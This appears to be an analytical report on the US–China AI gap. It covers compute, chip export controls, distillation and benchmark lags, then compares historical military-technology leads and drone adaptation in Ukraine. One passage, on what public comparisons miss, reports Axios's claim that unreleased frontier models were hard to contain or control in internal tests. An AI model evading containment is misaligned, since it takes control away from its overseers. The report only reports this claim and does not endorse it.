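American developers have roughly nine times as much compute as Chinese developers, by Parrack's estimate. They also have more money. Stanford's index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. It also counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones.

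Extra compute doesn't reliably produce a better model, though. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took almost 90 times as much compute as training DeepSeek's R1. The two models came out four weeks apart in early 2025 and scored about the same on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and did score higher, by 5 points, even though Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months later. That lead equals about four months of progress, which seems small for so much extra compute, but Moonshot could follow methods that OpenAI had to work out first.

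The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, tightening the rules at some times and loosening them at others. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 does calculations about as fast as the older H100 but has more memory. Nvidia had already introduced a faster generation of chips, which includes the B200.

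Chinese companies could also rent American chips without importing any. According to McGuire, White House officials say Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States to get a licence if the data centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

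By a rough calculation from Epoch's estimates of training compute, 750 H100s would need a little over five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to train GPT-5. This assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training. A Chinese company could still use a data centre below that limit to run models or try out ideas, but not to train a new frontier model in a reasonable time.

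It is hard to tell whether the controls have worked, because nobody can observe how close China would have been with free access to chips. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, McGuire, writing for CFR, argued that the American lead was holding and the controls were working. Others see the same period as proof that China can catch up despite them. If K3 did depend on chips in Thailand, the controls left open a major route to chips, and the years before November 2026 are a poor guide to what tighter controls would do.

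China's own chips are not yet an easy substitute. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

### Distillation

Chinese developers can save compute through distillation. They send questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers and train a weaker "student" model on them. Each answer may have taken a lot of compute to produce, but the developers can reuse it many times.

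A November 2026 Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), described a small example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

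Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had grown from academic experiments into ordinary industrial practice, and that companies were writing software to automate it and hiring people to prepare the material. In the documents reviewed, the government encourages distillation in general but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

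The Reuters investigation is good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence about how much it helped the best Chinese models, because the papers it describes mostly deal with smaller models and older teacher models such as GPT-4o.

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of using outputs from Claude Fable to train K3. McGuire says K3 often identifies itself as Claude, though a model could pick that up from the many Claude conversations on the internet. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique, and said they were open to acting if it involved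 intellectual property theft.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. McGuire says it can replace only part of the training process.

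The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven results point to distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few good examples in its training data and do badly in that area, as K3 did. But K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics, so K3 may just be weaker on the hardest problems of any kind.

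### Delays in late 2026

By late November there were signs that the restrictions were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not finished it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

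Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The News International (2026), in *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, also reports that the gap could widen.

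These accounts come from a few anonymous sources, and AI companies everywhere miss their deadlines. Chinese developers are also adapting. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. Defences against distillation may therefore achieve little unless every leading American company has them. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

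If the reports are right, the next year will help show how much Chinese models have depended on American technology. If they fall well behind after losing access to American chips and to answers from American models, they probably owed much of their earlier progress to both. If the lag hardly changes, Chinese engineering explains more of that progress.

### What public comparisons miss

All the measurements so far compare models that people outside the companies could test. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If so, the gap between the two countries' best models could be much larger than the gap between their public ones.

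Mythos Preview is an example of the delay. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it by 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, on 9 June. A comparison of public models would therefore have dated this level of ability three and a half months too late. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks they do less safety testing, so they probably hold models back for a shorter time.

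An unreleased model adds to national power only if somebody uses it. A company that considers a model too dangerous to sell could still use it in its own research to help build the next one. The company's government would not necessarily be able to use the model too.

Benchmarks also compare one copy of a model with another, so they don't measure the advantage of having enough chips to run more copies. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and each copy of its best model needs twice as much as a Chinese one, it can still run four and a half times as many copies. This would matter a lot for work that can be divided among copies, such as searching software for flaws.

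Cheap Chinese models could offset some of this advantage. In AISI's tests, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices include profit margins and discounts, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute each model needs. Kimi K3 is much more demanding to run than earlier Chinese models. It needs advanced data-centre chips, and American companies make almost all of the chips it runs on, according to McGuire.

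Low prices may also help Chinese developers by attracting more users. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the month to early October 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat that early outside tests suggested the model's strength was value for money more than a lead in ability. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, because many customers buy directly from developers. But if companies learn from how people use their models, as they do in RAND's model, the country with the best models may not learn the most.

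None of these tests measures how either country's armed forces use AI. A military unit that has worked with a model for six months might get more out of it than a rival gets from a better model that arrived last week.

### Compounding or catching up

The American lead in capability can grow even while China's lag in months stays the same, so a growing difference on a scale with no ceiling, such as Epoch's index or CAISI's, would be better evidence that the lead is compounding. If it were compounding, Chinese models would also take longer and longer to reach each new American level. American progress would speed up more than Chinese progress even when compute on both sides grew at similar rates, which would suggest that better models were helping to build their successors.

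If China were catching up, the difference in ability and the lag would both shrink, on private tests as well as public ones. Chinese models would also keep their places in the rankings after the next round of American releases.

Measured in months, the gap stayed about the same or narrowed slightly in 2025 and 2026. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and most other careful estimates are close to Epoch's earlier average of seven months. The gap shrank much faster in Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages, partly because scores were bunching near the top of the test.

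The American lead in ability may have grown. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries move apart, though The Decoder notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap. scaling01 found that Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year on Epoch's index, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. Each of these trends is based on only a few models. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, Chinese models were improving faster and would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends continued.

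A separate comparison suggests how the lag could stay short while the capability gap grew. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones, but 8 points lower on its index. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would have needed almost seven months to gain 8 points, so it had most likely sped up. In the earlier example of a leader that suddenly moves faster, the lag also fell while the capability gap grew.

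So far, China's lag in months has not grown, but China has not caught up in ability. The evidence that the American lead is compounding is suggestive but thin. One test is when Chinese models match Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 estimates will happen between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027. If they match it sooner, China is catching up faster than its past trend, but if they still haven't by the summer of 2027, the gap has widened.

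Even then, the gap could have widened for two reasons. American models might have pulled ahead because they were speeding up their own development, which would support the claim that leads build on themselves. Or Chinese developers might have fallen behind because the United States cut off their chips and their access to its models, which would show only that a leader can hold a follower back. It will be hard to separate the two, because the restrictions tightened just as AI began to do much of the work of AI research.

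## How long earlier military breakthroughs gave an advantage

In most earlier military races, the leader's advantage wore off, sometimes within months and sometimes over decades. France had the world's only seagoing ironclad, a steam warship with iron armour, for 14 months. No rival came close to matching American precision weapons until about 20 years after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Three clocks

Copying, countering and replacement, the three causes of obsolescence, proceed at different speeds and can happen in any order. An army that cannot build tanks, for example, may still be able to lay mines against them. The leader may also build the replacement itself, in which case it stays ahead but its older weapons lose much of their value.

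The table measures each advantage from when the weapon entered service, except that the advantage from nuclear weapons is measured from their first test and that from precision strike from its first large success.

| Breakthrough | Start | Copied | Countered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagoing ironclad (Gloire, France) | August 1860 | Britain's Warrior, October 1861 (14 months) | Guns that pierced similar armour, late 1862 (about 2 years) | Warrior, a larger ship with an iron hull (14 months) |
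| All-big-gun battleship (Dreadnought, Britain) | December 1906 | Germany's Nassau, October 1909 (34 months) | Mines and torpedoes, partly, by 1914 (about 8 years) | Britain's Orion, with bigger guns, January 1912 (5 years) |
| Atomic bomb (United States) | July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 (4 years) | Soviet ability to retaliate, late 1950s (over 10 years) | Hydrogen bomb, November 1952 (7 years) |
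| Hydrogen bomb (United States) | November 1952 | Soviet partial version, August 1953 (9 months), and full version, November 1955 (3 years) | Soviet ability to retaliate, late 1950s (about 5 years) | Nothing so far |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads (United States) | June 1970 | Soviet missiles, about 1975 (5 years) | Missile submarines, already at sea in 1970 | Nothing so far |
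| Precision strike (United States) | January 1991 | China, about 2010 (about 20 years) | Decoys and dispersal, partly, in 1999 (8 years) | Nothing clear so far |

A rival's first copy of a new ship or bomb rarely ends the leader's advantage, because the rival still has to build a fleet or an arsenal. For the same reason, the leader's own first weapon rarely gives it much of an advantage.

### The ironclads

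Gloire was a wooden frigate covered in iron plates about 11 centimetres thick. Breemer (2011) points out in *The Great Race* that steam engines, iron hulls and explosive shells had all existed for years. Its French designer, Dupuy de Lôme, combined steam power, armour and shell-firing guns in one large ship. He promised that one such ship among wooden ones would be like a lion in a flock of sheep.

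Napoleon III hoped the new fleet would frighten Britain into supporting his plans to change Europe's borders. According to Andrew Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, the French ambassador warned in 1860 that Britain could lose its dockyards if it opposed France over the future of what is now Romania. The threat failed, and Britain fortified the dockyards, kept its wooden fleet strong and built Warrior, which was nearly twice the size of Gloire.

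Lambert's lists of ships show that the French lead was small. France's monopoly on seagoing ironclads consisted of one ship, because its second entered service in January 1862, more than two months after Britain completed Warrior. France then pulled ahead, with six to Britain's four at the end of 1862, but two years later Britain had eight and France still had six.

Guns that could pierce this armour came almost as quickly. In late 1862 the engineer Joseph Whitworth fired a 70-pound shot through a copy of Warrior's side. This was a problem for Britain but a bigger one for France, because British armour was at least 25% stronger than French armour, and a new British gun could pierce any French ship, while existing French guns could do little against armour. Gloire's wooden hull also decayed, and the French navy removed the ship from its list in 1879, according to the Naval Historical Center.

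France's inventions built on each other, so the accumulation premise held. France put shell-firing guns throughout its fleet in 1837, completed the first battleship designed for steam in 1852, and had Gloire in service in 1860. Dupuy de Lôme designed both ships. But the retention premise failed. Britain soon followed each time, and it could make better use of the same ideas because it had more shipyards and produced over four times as much iron.

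Britain had waited on purpose. Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the design of its warships, wrote in 1858 that a country with so large a navy should not make changes that would require a new class of expensive ships until a foreign power did so first. This was a sensible policy because Britain could build faster than its rivals, as long as it noticed in time what they were building.

### Dreadnought

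Half a century later, Britain stopped waiting. Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head from 1904, wanted a battleship that could outfight any ship afloat, and the result was Dreadnought. According to 1914-1918-Online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, a typical battleship had four 12-inch guns, an assortment of smaller ones, and a top speed of 15 to 18 knots. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and its turbines could sustain almost 21 knots without the frequent breakdowns of older engines. Having only one size of heavy gun also made aiming easier, because gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed and could not easily tell apart the splashes from guns of different sizes.

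Portsmouth Dockyard laid the keel of the battleship HMS Dreadnought in October 1905, and the ship entered service 14 months later. Germany's first equivalent, Nassau, entered service 34 months after that. The first American equivalents, which the US Navy had begun planning before Dreadnought appeared, followed in early 1910.

Britain gained less from these 34 months than the dates suggest. For the first year and a half it had only one ship of the new kind. By the time Nassau entered service, Britain had four dreadnought battleships and three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but were faster and had thinner armour. It fought no naval war during that time. Britain benefited more from the delay and expense it imposed on Germany. German designers had been working on ships with only four heavy guns and had to revise their plans. Germany's new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which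 connects the Baltic with the North Sea, and Germany did not finish widening it until the summer of 1914.

Dreadnought also made Britain's own battleships outdated. The National Interest's *This One Battleship Changed Naval Warfare Forever* puts Britain's lead at 25 first-class battleships before Dreadnought and at one ship of the newest class afterwards. This exaggerates the loss, because the older ships could still fight. If an old battleship was worth half a dreadnought, a lead of 25 old ships would be worth 12.5 new ones. A rival could then draw level by building 13 more dreadnoughts than Britain, where before it would have needed 25 more battleships of the old type.

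Germany could take advantage of this by replacing weak ships with strong ones. Weapons and Warfare notes that the four ships of the Nassau class, at 18,900 tons each, replaced four old battleships of 7,600 tons. Dreadnoughts even larger than the Nassaus replaced eight coast-defence ships of 3,500 tons.

Dreadnought could not reset the rate at which each country could build. The German navy's chief planner, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, to give Germany a real chance in a defensive war. According to Bönker (2015), *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, Germany planned three large ships a year in 1906 and raised this to four in 1908. Britain responded in 1909 with a huge building programme and new taxes. Germany struggled to raise money for the navy, and critics at home wanted it to spend more on the army.

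When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17. Including ships under construction, the totals were 45 and 26. Germany had just under 60% of the British total by either count, short of the two thirds Tirpitz wanted. Bönker concludes that Britain had won the naval race almost as soon as it started.

*Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) traces this strength to merchant shipping. British-built or British-owned ships carried 80–90% of ocean trade, so Britain had enormous shipyards that could also build warships. Ross says they could build them far faster than anyone else, but this is only partly true of dreadnoughts. The first was finished so quickly because its builders used guns and turrets already made for other ships. The next, Bellerophon, took about 26 months, the same as Nassau.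 Britain's main advantage was that it could build and pay for more ships at once.

Building Dreadnought helped Britain build better battleships. Orion, completed in January 1912, had 13.5-inch guns, and the later Queen Elizabeth class had 15-inch guns and burned oil instead of coal. But other countries could buy that knowledge too, and by 1910 a British company had built Brazil a more powerful ship than Dreadnought.

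### Was the reset a mistake?

Historians have argued for decades about Fisher's decision to build Dreadnought. Herwig, in *New Course*, thinks that Dreadnought and the battlecruiser Invincible, along with Fisher's other reforms, effectively blunted the German challenge. Arthur Marder, whose five-volume history long dominated the subject, also saw Dreadnought as a response to Germany. He argued that other navies were about to build such ships anyway, and that Fisher made sure Britain built one first.

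John Brooks argued in 2007 that Fisher had taken a needless risk. Britain was in a strong position in 1905, and Germany was not yet designing anything similar. Under the old policy, Britain could have kept improving its existing type of battleship and put off an expensive race until somebody else started it.

A third group of historians, including Jon Sumida, Charles Fairbanks and Nicholas Lambert, doubts that Fisher wanted a new generation of battleships at all. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, summarises their work and largely agrees. Fisher needed to save money, and he thought torpedoes were making battleships too vulnerable in European waters. He wanted submarines and small torpedo craft to protect Britain, and fast battlecruisers to protect its trade and empire. The naval budget for 1905–06 included four armoured cruisers, later cut to three, and only one battleship. Ross suggests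 that Dreadnought was partly a demonstration of technology that Fisher meant to use elsewhere. The navy preferred battleships and kept building them.

This interpretation has critics too. *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015) objects that its supporters believe the Admiralty disguised its real policy and destroyed the documents that would have revealed it. This lets them dismiss surviving documents that contradict them and excuse the lack of supporting ones. The objection is strongest against claims about secret plans. Fisher's preference for battlecruisers is better established because he wrote about it often. In a 1904 paper, for example, he called battleships "as we have hitherto known them" useless.

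Whether the reset was a mistake depends mostly on how soon another country would have built such a ship. The first American ones took over three years to build and were smaller, so Britain could probably have waited until 1907 or so and still had plenty of its own by 1910. That supports Brooks. But waiting would have gained Britain a few years' delay, during which it would have kept spending money on ships that were about to be outclassed. Since Britain stayed ahead anyway, the mistake, if it was one, probably wasted money more than it weakened Britain's security.

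According to Bönker, British naval planners worried more about France and Russia, and about the cost of defending an empire, than about Germany until well after 1906. This is another reason to be careful with accounts that centre on Germany. If Fisher was not thinking mainly of Germany, it is hard to credit him with a plan to ruin Tirpitz, though Germany would still have had to respond.

### The atomic monopoly

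The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, on 29 August 1949. Its scientists had copied the American design with help from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. In July 1949, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

For those four years only the United States had the atomic bomb, yet the Soviet Union gave up very little. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

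One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). None of them was ready to use, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one.

Delivering the bombs was just as hard. Through 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. The B-29s that the United States sent to Britain during the Berlin blockade could not carry atomic bombs, though many people took their deployment for a nuclear threat.

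The bomb also could not remove the threat from the Soviet army. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million in 1947. Western planners believed that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, though many turned out to be far below full strength. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

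American leaders were also reluctant to use the bomb again. President Truman kept the bomb under civilian control, regarded it as a last resort and rejected the idea of attacking the Soviet Union before the Soviets had one. A threat to destroy cities was hard to believe in a dispute over, say, the government of Czechoslovakia.

The monopoly still had some value. The bomb helped bring about Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much it contributed. It may also have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, or from going further in Europe, but nobody can know what he would have done without it. It is easier to argue that the monopoly brought little lasting gain, since the Soviet position in Europe was firmer in 1949 than in 1945.

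The United States also built a large arsenal only as its nuclear monopoly ended. It had about 300 bombs in 1950 and over 1,000 in 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 100. American nuclear superiority was therefore more usable in the early 1950s than during the monopoly. But by then a war carried some risk of Soviet atomic bombs falling on American allies, and by the late 1950s on American cities.

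*Cavalry to Computer* (Krepinevich 1994) notes that the Soviet Union built a nuclear force to rival the American one despite terrible war damage and a much lower national income. Nuclear weapons were cheap for the amount of destruction they could cause.

The atomic bomb led directly to the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. The first American device, tested in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed some 80 tons and no aircraft could carry it. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a less powerful bomb that used some of the same reactions, and it tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

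Each breakthrough helped with the next, but it helped followers at least as much as the leader. The United States took over seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took a little over six years, and China, which first tested an atomic bomb in 1964, took 32 months. Later countries knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had to find out for themselves.

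### Missiles with several warheads

In June 1970 the United States began deploying Minuteman III, a missile with three nuclear warheads that could each hit a different target. The technology was attractive because it could overwhelm Soviet missile defences and multiply the number of warheads without adding missiles. By 1975 the country had 550 of these missiles, with 1,650 warheads. The arms agreement the two sides signed in 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads, so it did not restrict this advantage.

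The Soviet Union began deploying similar missiles around 1975, and it had more to gain from them because its missiles were larger. The biggest could eventually carry ten warheads each. When each missile has one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for every enemy missile it wants to destroy. With ten warheads per missile and two aimed at each target, one missile can threaten five. By the late 1970s many American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles.

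As with Dreadnought, the innovator had started a new contest in which its old advantage mattered less, and this time the rival was better placed to win part of it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could use its extra warheads to win with a first strike, because both had missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find. Both countries used what they had learned to build more accurate missiles, and both added thousands of warheads without becoming much safer.

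### Precision strike

In early 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks. Fewer than a tenth of the bombs and missiles they used were guided, but television pictures of guided bombs hitting individual buildings persuaded many people that war had changed. Krepinevich points out that American aircraft had already dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War.

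The length of this lead depends on the starting date. It would be about 40 years instead of 20 if counted from 1968, when American aircraft first used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. Potential rivals had also noticed the change before the Gulf War. According to the foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), Soviet military writers of the mid to late 1970s already seemed to believe that a period of major change in warfare had begun. But the Soviet Union lacked the electronics industry it needed to keep up.

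Of the five cases, guided weapons best support the idea that leads build on themselves. Laser-guided bombs worked badly through cloud and smoke, so the United States developed cheap kits, first used in 1999, that guided ordinary bombs by satellite. Guided weapons made up more than half of the bombs and missiles it used in Afghanistan in 2001 and about two thirds of those it used in Iraq in 2003. These weapons helped the United States win quick battlefield victories with few losses, but they helped much less against the insurgencies that followed.

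The lead may have lasted so long partly because nobody could challenge it. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and China was still poor. By about 2010 China had fielded a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers, and in 2015 Russia fired long-range cruise missiles into Syria. Cheaper countermeasures appeared sooner, as in 1999, when Serbian forces used decoys and hid their vehicles from NATO aircraft. Russia later used jamming, another cheaper countermeasure, to throw many satellite-guided weapons off course in Ukraine.

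### Weapons and the way armies use them

In one of the best-known essays on the pattern behind such cases, Krepinevich counts as many as ten military revolutions since the 14th century. In each, armed forces combined new technology with new ways of fighting and organising, and became far more effective, often tenfold or more. The transition can be slow. Navies took about 50 years to get from wooden sailing ships to dreadnoughts, while the shift to nuclear weapons, with their missiles and doctrines, took about 15.

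He concludes that monopolies are temporary, and that smaller powers can sometimes get ahead by thinking and organising better. Japan built a first-rate aircraft carrier force with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's, but could not keep up once the United States had mobilised.

Krepinevich also describes a lead that did build on itself. In the 15th century, gunpowder artillery became powerful enough to break castle walls, but only rich rulers could afford much of it. They used it to subdue weaker neighbours and rebellious nobles, which brought in more money for artillery. Krepinevich calls this a snowball effect and thinks it helped the kings of France and Spain centralise power. But several large states were absorbing weaker ones at the same time, so none came to dominate Europe.

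The political scientist Stephen Biddle objects that accounts like this give technology too much credit. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he tried to explain why the attackers in the Gulf War lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. American tanks had excellent sights and guns, but US Marines in much older tanks also had very low losses. Iraqi troops made basic mistakes. They put tanks behind piles of loose sand, which did not stop shells and showed the Americans where to aim, and they often failed to post lookouts. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis avoided such mistakes or the Americans lost their advanced equipment. Biddle concluded that the low losses came from the combination of new technology and a large difference in skill.

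Biddle developed the argument in *Military Power* (2004). By 1918, armies had learned to survive modern firepower by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups and coordinating infantry with artillery. He argues that these methods still work, and that better weapons mainly increase the losses of armies that have not mastered those methods. In 1944, for instance, well-prepared German defenders in Normandy stopped a British attack that had far more tanks and huge air support. The Dupuy Institute quotes its founder's similar view that armies have usually been slow to find tactics that suit their new weapons.

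Biddle and Krepinevich both say that technology alone is not enough, but they disagree about whether new weapons eventually make the old methods useless. Krepinevich thinks they do, and compares the change to water freezing suddenly after a long fall in temperature. Biddle sees mostly continuity. His evidence is strong for land battles between conventional armies, but it has less bearing on ships. It has almost none on nuclear weapons, because soldiers can survive much more artillery fire by taking cover and spreading out, but no such technique would have saved a city from a hydrogen bomb.

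### What five famous weapons can show about AI

The two naval cases are the most useful comparison, because Britain was second in one, first in the other, and won both. Being first mattered less than being able to build and pay for more ships. If AI is similar, the American advantage in chips should matter more than a lead of a few months in models. But both cases come from one country and one industry, and chips are easier to buy from abroad than a fleet.

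Chinese AI models trail American ones by four to eight months, which is shorter than any of the copying times in the table. The comparison is inexact because the copying times end with a warship in service or a working bomb, while the AI figures end with a model that armed forces may not yet be using. Still, France could do little with its longer lead of 14 months.

None of the five leads became permanent, but that is weak evidence that a lead never could. If each breakthrough had a 20% chance of giving its owner permanent dominance, there would still be about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5) that none of the five would do so. The cases also cannot test the main reason for thinking AI might be different, which is that AI, unlike a battleship, already does much of the work of building better versions of itself.

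The sample is also biased, because people remember these weapons for their drama. Navy General Board, a naval history site, notes that the idea of a battleship with heavy guns of one size predated Dreadnought, and that the ship's fame has led historians to draw too sharp a line between what came before and after it. Weapons that were expected to be revolutionary but failed are rarely included in lists of breakthroughs, so the lists exaggerate how much breakthroughs achieve. The Hoover Institution similarly argues that for every armed force that embraced change and won, there is a counterexample.

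Looking at famous weapons can also make leads seem shorter than they usually are. Weapons tend to become famous when rivals notice them and race to respond, which is when leads are most likely to be short. Allied codebreakers read many German messages during the Second World War, and their advantage lasted because Germany never realised how much they could read. Stealth aircraft also gave a longer lead than most of the weapons in the table. The ironclads, battleships and nuclear weapons all belonged to great powers whose rivals were also great powers and could afford to catch up, while the African armies that faced European machine guns in the 1890s mostly could not.

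A fairer test would take a complete list, such as every new type of warship that Britain and France ordered between 1840 and 1914, and measure how long each type gave an advantage, including those that gave none. The bias towards famous cases is a particular problem for AI because the most important leads may be in models that companies have not released, and rivals cannot copy or counter those models until they know about them.

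## How quickly AI-enabled military capabilities become outdated

The parts of an AI-enabled weapon become outdated at different times. A small attack drone depends on an airframe, a link to its pilot, software that helps it find a target, and a trained crew. An enemy who learns to block the link can make the drone useless, even if everything else about it is new.

The parts of an armed force also age at different speeds. Developers replace their best AI models within months, while chips last for years. Dotterrer notes for the Modern War Institute that in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI computing clusters still ran mainly on chips from the H200's generation, which was no longer Nvidia's newest.

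Ships and aircraft serve for decades, and ideas about how to fight can be just as slow to change. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) gives the example of "multidomain operations", which means fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online as a single campaign. The concept is almost a decade old, but many European armed forces have still not put it into practice.

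Long-lived equipment becomes a problem if science suddenly speeds up. In a thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030, so the next decade brings as much progress as a century would have at the old rate. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, detection research would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service. A navy can update a submarine's software but can't easily make a finished hull quieter.

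### From radio control to onboard targeting

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of how quickly AI-enabled military capabilities become outdated, because both sides have had to adapt under fire. Sweijs and colleagues interviewed 28 officers, officials and others in Kyiv in autumn 2025, but did not visit the front or see classified data. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians. Both studies are better evidence about Ukraine's adaptation than about Russia's.

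Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show the drone's camera feed. In 2023 they mainly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Defenders could jam these bands, and anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch the drone's video and see where it was going.

Drone pilots moved to other frequencies to avoid jamming. By 2025, according to Molloy, FPV drones were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so jamming the whole range took far more equipment than either side had along the front. Many drones also switched to digital video links that hop between frequencies. Jamming still did a lot of damage. One Ukrainian operator told Sweijs and colleagues about losing 15 reconnaissance drones in one day, and others said that GPS was "dead" in contested areas.

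Russia then turned to drones that do not use radio. A Ukrainian drone instructor told RBC-Ukraine, in *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*, that jamming had made Russian drones less effective, so the Russians adopted an older idea, control by wire. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and jammers do not affect the signal inside it. It can also fly down stairs and into tunnels, where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact.

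Defenders had to stop these fibre-optic drones physically. In 2025 the Kyiv Independent described kilometres-long tunnels of netting over entire roads. Soldiers also wanted shotguns, because a rifle bullet is unlikely to hit something so small and fast. The spool of fibre makes the drone heavier, and the fibre catches on trees, so in the woods of Russia's Kursk region the drones had to fly slowly enough for Ukrainian soldiers to shoot them down.

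The other way to get around jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. Sweijs and colleagues describe two Ukrainian technologies. One lets a drone navigate without GPS or a radio link by comparing its camera's view with the expected view. The other, "last mile targeting", locks onto the pixels of a target that someone has already approved, so the drone can still hit it after jamming cuts the connection.

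None of these measures completely replaced the one before. An interviewee in Molloy's study said radio-controlled drones were still useful, and both armies fly them alongside fibre-optic ones. A countermeasure usually limited where and when a weapon worked, and its users then looked for places where it still worked.

### How long adaptation takes

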